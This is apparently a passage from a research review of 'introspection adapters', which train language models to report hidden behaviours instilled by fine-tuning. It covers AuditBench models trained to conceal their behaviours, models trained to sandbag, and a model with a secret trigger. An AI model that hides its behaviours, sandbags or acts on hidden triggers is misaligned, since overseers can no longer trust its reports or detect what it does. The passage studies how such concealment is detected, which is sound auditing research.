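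The reports were often correct even for copies not used to train the adapter. In a version of the experiment with Qwen3 models, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7 per cent with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent with 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10 per cent at every size, so size alone didn't improve reporting.

A harder test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours they were also trained not to admit. With the adapter, 50 of them described their behaviour correctly at least once. Shenoy and colleagues also gave the adapter to an AI agent that investigates models and makes ten guesses about each. It succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool. Much of the adapter's ability is specific to the kinds of behaviour in its training set. For Qwen3 14B, an adapter trained on seven categories was right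 64.4 per cent of the time on new behaviours from those categories, but only about 10 per cent on AuditBench.

### Reports of behaviours that don't exist

An adapter trained only on models with something to report tends to report something. When Shenoy and colleagues attached theirs to the original Llama, many of its answers described behaviours from the adapter's training set. They also tried it on two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag, or hide their abilities. These models' answers described some kind of sandbagging 33.0 per cent of the time, compared with 15.8 per cent for models with other hidden behaviours. If half the models an auditor examined were sandbagging, about a third of such reports would be false. The details were also usually wrong, because the answers copied the form of the training examples, which involved passwords and school subjects.

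Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested an introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, one of which had no hidden behaviour. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers was right. The adapter scored 100 per cent on a model that mixed French phrases into its English answers, and zero on one that switched to French after a secret trigger. Across all eight models, 59 per cent of the answers described the wrong distinctive behaviour.

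A model trained to identify texts that were in its training data could fail in the same way. If the examples for this task include few texts from outside that data, the model will learn to favor answering yes.

### Was the ability already there?

Shenoy and colleagues think their adapter brings out an ability that models already have. Their main evidence is that it takes little training. The smallest kind of adapter, attached to one layer of Qwen3 14B, did 68.9 per cent as well as the full version. Adding a single fixed pattern to the activations of one layer made correct reports 2.38 times as frequent as they were without any adapter. That pattern is the same for every copy, so it can't contain the descriptions, and the information must already be in each copy's activations.

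This is a good argument that the information is there, but a weaker one that models have a dormant ability to report it. *Who does the confessing and will they confess to anything*, a forum post with a workshop poster, describes a small experiment in which an activation pattern for the role of a "spy", which is unrelated to self-reporting, raised Llama's detection rate to about the adapter's level. In one example, the right answer was that the model structures every explanation as a circular journey, and the model described conversations as journeys that bring the user "full circle". That may be a report of the behaviour or just an instance of it.

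Singh and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that fine-tuning installs a mechanism for one particular task. They still consider a fine-tuning experiment by Dillon Plunkett and others the most carefully controlled positive result on self-reports. Plunkett's group trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats or refrigerators for 100 imaginary people. Each person weighed five attributes differently, using random weights that never appeared in the training data. When asked how much they valued each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their choices. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero, so common sense about the options doesn't explain the result.

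Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for imaginary people who weren't in those examples. It also raised it for preferences the models had before any of this fine-tuning, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. This is hard to explain if the training taught only facts about particular people. But Singh and colleagues point out that anyone who can sample the models' choices can estimate the weights, as the experimenters did.

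The same training can also produce true reports in one model and false ones in another. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained pairs of small adapters with the same data, settings and starting values, one on an early version of a model and one on a later version. Both versions made the relevant decisions well, but only the later one described them accurately. The researchers kept 32 pairs in which both adapters produced reports in the proper form, but the early one scored below 0.3 for faithfulness and the later one above 0.9. Because they selected pairs for this difference, the sample can't be used to estimate how often it occurs. The pairs show that a model can learn to produce well-formed reports about itself without learning to produce true ones, and that the result depends on what the model was like before training.

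### Changes that nobody intended

In the adapter experiments, researchers deliberately trained each behaviour into the model. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied side effects instead. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Many had undergone training unrelated to safety. They gave each one 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as cyberattacks and fraud, and measured how much more or less compliant it was than the original model.

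They then trained adapters to make a model report whether it had become safer or riskier in a given category, and by how much. Besides a standard adapter, they built one that separately processes the original model's output and the change made by fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained probes on the activations. Each score below is the mean of accuracy and a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, averaged over both families of models.

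| Average score | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without an adapter | 12.9 | 14.6 | 14.9 |
| Always the most common answer | 39.5 | 30.4 | 33.7 |
| Probe | 48.5 | 54.1 | 36.8 |
| Standard adapter | 51.9 | 49.4 | 35.3 |
| Adapter with separate inputs | 52.1 | 52.3 | 41.3 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than random guessing, which scores about 25. Training clearly helped, but the adapters had no consistent advantage over the probe. Both adapters beat it on new models with familiar categories but lost to it on familiar models. When both the models and the categories were new, only the adapter with separate inputs beat the probe, and the standard adapter barely beat always giving the most common answer. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these scores alone don't show a clear practical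 advantage for adapters. Unlike a probe, an adapter can also write a description of the change, and another language model scored these descriptions higher than the ones models gave without an adapter.

The answers depended on the models' weights. Yoshida and colleagues found ten pairs of models in which the two models' behaviour had shifted in opposite directions and both answered correctly for all 50 wordings of the question. The question and the adapter were the same for both models, so only their fine-tuning could explain the different answers. Copying activations from one model into the other tended to shift the second model's answer towards the first's. These answers come close to being grounded in Lindsey's sense, but the researchers chose pairs that had made no mistakes, so other answers may be less grounded.

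### Behaviour is a poor guide to the data

The adapters produce descriptions of what a model tends to do, and none of them recovers a training text. Anyone studying the model's training data has to infer its contents from those descriptions.

In one test, Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher, with the answers in cipher too. With the adapter, an automated summary identified the willingness to answer harmful requests in seven of the nine models at least once. But the reports didn't mention a cipher, which was the most distinctive thing about the training data. Shenoy and colleagues attribute this to the ciphers' names appearing only in the users' messages, which the models hadn't learned to write.

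Inferring training data from a model's self-reports can also give the wrong answer. One model in Kutsyk and Zieliński's tests was trained only on questions that paired numbers with places, and its answers were formerly German cities such as Danzig. It then brought up German nationalism and Nazi-era history in other conversations, and some of its self-reports described this behavior. Anyone who took those reports as descriptions of the training data would wrongly expect it to contain nationalist writing.

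Kutsyk and Zieliński also developed an adapter that they train separately for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data, so its user must already have the data. They applied it at several points in the training of the model that switched to French. At step 100 of 160, the model had been training on French answers from the start but still switched languages unreliably, and it gave a correct report for at most 8 of the 100 questions. From step 120, when it had mostly learned to switch, it reported correctly for more than 50. They take this as evidence that the reports reflect the model's state and don't just repeat the data. This also makes such reports a poor record of exposure, because a single ordinary document in pretraining would normally change a model's behaviour much less than 100 steps of training on French answers.

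### Controls for a trained report

If a model is trained to report what was in its training data, it should be tested on subjects that weren't in the examples used to teach it to report. Otherwise, it may have learned that the right answer for *Moby-Dick* is "yes" the same way it would learn any other fact. Most of these studies include some version of this control.

Comparing a model trained on labelled texts with an untrained loss test would be unfair, because training can also help outside methods. It did when Yin and colleagues trained a copy of a model to reconstruct candidate texts. The right comparison is a cross-trained model like the one Binder and colleagues used for questions about behaviour, with the first model's outputs on each text added to its labelled examples. None of the studies in the table includes this comparison.

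| Study | Equally trained outside model | Texts matched on loss | Subjects absent from the reporting training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | No | No | New texts, but with the same gap in dates |
| Prato and colleagues | No | No | Yes, new diarists |
| Shenoy and colleagues | No | No | Yes, new behaviours |
| Yoshida and colleagues | No, but a probe | No | Yes, new models and categories |
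| Kutsyk and Zieliński, own adapter | No | No | No |

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* proposes further checks for reports about changes to a model's activations. They include a sham trial, in which nothing changes, and a model trained to succeed, which shows that the test can detect access when it exists. Both would be easy to adapt to reports about training data. For example, an experimenter could assign the labels "member" and "non-member" at random and check that the model then learns nothing useful about new texts.

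No study in the table matches texts on loss, the most important control for telling a new inference from real access. The reporting examples need to be matched as well as the test texts. If members have lower losses in the examples, training will reward the model for answering according to loss, and it may never learn to use anything else. If the losses are equal, the model can do well only by finding some other trace. It might miss a trace that exists because there were too few examples or the trace was too weak. But if it succeeded on new texts and the outside model did not, low loss could not explain its answers.
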